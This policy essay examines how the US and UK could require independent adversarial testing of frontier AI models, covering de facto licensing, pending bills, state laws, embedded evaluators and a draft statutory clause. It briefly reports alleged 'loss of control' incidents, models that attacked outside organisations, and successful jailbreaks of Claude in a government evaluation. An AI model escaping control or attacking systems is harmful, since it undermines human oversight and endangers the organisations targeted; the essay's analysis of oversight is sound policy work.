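*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's steps add up to a licensing system, though it concedes that no single step created one. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just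 seen the government take a competitor's products offline.

Some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) could find no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and companies' likely judgement that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The White House has kept the finished framework secret.

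There are reasonable arguments that the government is not licensing models. The order disclaims licensing, the government restricted one company's models for 19 days over a specific concern, and Kessler said that sending an "is informed" letter is a different process from issuing a licence. AP reports that by September Trump was encouraging "self-policing" by the industry, which suggests the government does not think it is licensing models.

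Courts also limit how much officials can pressure companies to accept testing. In a separate dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that this was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling didn't concern export controls, but a company that suffered retaliation for refusing a test could cite it.

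"De facto licensing" still seems a fair description of June and July 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI in practice needed the government's approval before they could offer their best models widely. But it was a poor substitute for a testing law. A licence applicant can usually find out what it has to show and appeal a refusal, while these two companies had no published standard to meet. Like the owners of nuclear plants in the 1990s, they had practical reasons to cooperate with a process that no regulation required.

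### What a federal testing law might look like

The most direct proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. The programme would have to include attacks by red teams "with expertise comparable to sophisticated malicious actors", and independent outside assessments where feasible.

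A developer would have to comply with these duties before releasing a model, but the model wouldn't have to pass a test. The department would report the risks it found and recommend safeguards, but could not impose them. A company could therefore take part, receive a report of serious risks and release the model the next day, though it might struggle to justify that decision to a jury if something went wrong.

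Under the bill, a company that refused would pay at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, with no maximum. This penalty would be much harder to treat as a business expense than the one under the Defense Production Act.

The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish a test, so it is unclear whether a company that has handed everything over may release its model while it waits. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding, so the wait could be long. The computing threshold could also become outdated as developers learn to train capable models with fewer operations, and the department could change it only if Congress passed a resolution approving the change. The bill covers attacks on models but doesn't mention attacks on the companies that build them. If the department collected the weights of every leading model, it would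 itself become an attractive target for thieves.

The bill has had no action since the day it was introduced, when the Senate referred it to a committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. A longer draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn has a part whose headings match the bill's main sections, so the idea could survive in that draft.

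Later proposals differ on who should do the testing. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to do it, because he thinks outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his American AI Security Act, which he introduced with a Republican, Mike Lawler, on 10 November 2026. Trahan argues that the government can't check every model and should instead accredit private organisations to work inside AI companies. Anthropic's draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises, also relies on private evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department.

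| Proposal | Who tests? | Does release depend on the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | On taking part, but not on the result |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, within 30 days plus a possible 30 more | Generally yes, since the developer must carry out the NSA's recommendations, but it may release the model if the government misses its deadline |
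| Anthropic's draft | The developer, with regular reviews by registered outside evaluators | No, unless the Commerce Department persuades a federal judge to halt the model |

Under Anthropic's draft, the department could halt a model only if it showed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model, which would rule out another letter like the one of 12 June. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that provision, although it also said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

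Two other proposals would combine federal oversight of AI with limits on state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June, would require audits of leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

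Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for a law on the safety of the most advanced models and sees some Republican support, but warns that divided government makes the law's scope and timing uncertain. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

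### State laws

California and New York have passed the best-known state laws on the most capable models. Both mainly require disclosure.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that it involved none. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

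New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It doesn't require companies to let anyone attack their models or computer systems either.

Requiring outside audits would go further. California's legislature passed such a requirement in 2024 in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly reviews by an outside auditor, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. States may have returned to the idea since then, because Baker Botts writes that Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan without trying to defeat a safeguard, so a state that wanted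 adversarial testing would have to require it explicitly in the law.

Lawsuits could give states another way to require outside testing. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In a settlement, the state could demand outside testing as one of the terms, and a court could then enforce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

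### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. But the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose both.

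Anthropic announced the broadest access so far on 15 October, when it let six employees of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, work inside the company. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI differ in some important ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
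|---|---|---|
| Access | Company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, for a team of six over four months |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and substantive talks with staff who aren't pre-approved unless OpenAI is told |
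| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings | Two reports, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes most of Apollo's. METR's terms are not typical even at Anthropic, which plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

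OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the agreements fell short of this. She compared the access to that of an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and had no Slack. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen over time. The limits on conversations matter because an employee may know about a problem that isn't in the documents an assessor requested.

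These agreements go well beyond the access that most outside evaluators had at the end of 2025. But they mostly let outsiders check the companies' claims about how models behave in training and use, and none of the published terms provides for outsiders to try to break into a company's network. The companies also choose the evaluators, and no regulator can require them to renew the agreements. If a company publicly promised an independent evaluation and then quietly dropped it, the Federal Trade Commission might claim that it had deceived consumers, but that would not produce a test.

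### Britain tests by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and no Act of Parliament appears to give it the power to demand access to a model. It tests models with companies' consent. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that jailbreaks got the model to give "answers that should have been prevented", so voluntary tests can be adversarial and find weaknesses.

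If a company refused, the institute would have little legal recourse. It could test a public version of the model as an ordinary user, subject to the company's terms. Attacking the company's own systems without permission would normally be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

The government has put diplomacy ahead of legislation. In a statement on 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering independent checks, human oversight and the disclosure of risks. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September. A compact could encourage countries to pass testing laws, but it would not give the institute the power to enter a company without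 its consent.

Parliament could give the institute such a power. It has already let Ofcom order a telecoms company to undergo a specified attack by an outside tester. But most leading AI developers are American and may keep their weights and security staff abroad, so a British law would probably have to make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain.

### A model clause for the United States

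A federal clause that requires outside tests might read like this:

> 1. Before first releasing a covered model, and once a year afterwards, the developer must have an independent tester attack the model's safeguards and the systems that store its weights.
> 2. The developer hires the tester from a list that the Secretary of Commerce publishes. The developer must get written consent from any supplier whose systems the tester will attack.
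> 3. The Secretary approves a written scope that names the systems, the permitted methods and the resources of the imagined attacker. The developer has ten working days to file an objection with an administrative judge, and no penalty begins until the judge has ruled.
> 4. The weights stay on the developer's systems. Only the developer, the tester and named officials may see the full report. The Secretary publishes yearly totals.
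> 5. If the tester reports a serious weakness, the Secretary may order the developer to fix it by a set date. The tester may not impose penalties.
> 6. The developer may release the model once the tester has reported, or 30 days after the Secretary approves the scope, whichever comes first, unless the developer caused the delay.
> 7. A developer that refuses the test must pay $1 million for each day it refuses.

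The most obvious problem is that no agency has this authority today, and the clause would grant it. Its first paragraph uses the word "attack" and names both targets so that a court would not have to infer the power from vaguer wording. "Covered model" would need an equally clear definition.

The developer hires the tester because of the Fourth Amendment. Few rules apply specifically to AI developers, so a court might not treat them as a closely regulated industry, and federal employees would probably need consent or a warrant to test them. Even with a hired tester, a court might treat the test as a government search because the law requires it, so the third paragraph gives the developer a hearing before any penalty. The drawback of this arrangement is that the developer knows the test is coming, though a few managers could keep it secret from the security staff.

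The fourth paragraph protects trade secrets by specifying in advance who may see the results. It is harder to say whether the government can demand access at all as a condition of allowing a model's release. A model that can break into computer systems seems closer to the pesticides in *Monsanto* than to the raisins in *Horne*, but no court has decided this.

The fifth paragraph leaves official decisions to an official, so the private tester has no public power. It also avoids the vagueness that led a court to throw out the order against LabMD, because the Secretary would order the repair of a weakness that the tester had found. The written scope serves a purpose similar to that of the design basis threat.

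Free speech may be the least predictable problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but thinks any system that licenses them should include First Amendment protections. The clause delays release, so a developer could call it an unlawful restraint on publication. The 30-day limit makes the clause easier to defend, as does letting the developer release the model whatever the test finds. The strongest challenge would come from a company that wants to let anyone download its weights, because that looks more like publishing than selling a service does.

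The clause would not cover a model that a company never releases, even though some of the models that attacked outside organisations in 2026 were research versions. Congress could make the duty begin when training ends, but the government would then find it harder to defend the test as a condition of selling a dangerous product and would have to rely more on a warrant or the company's consent.
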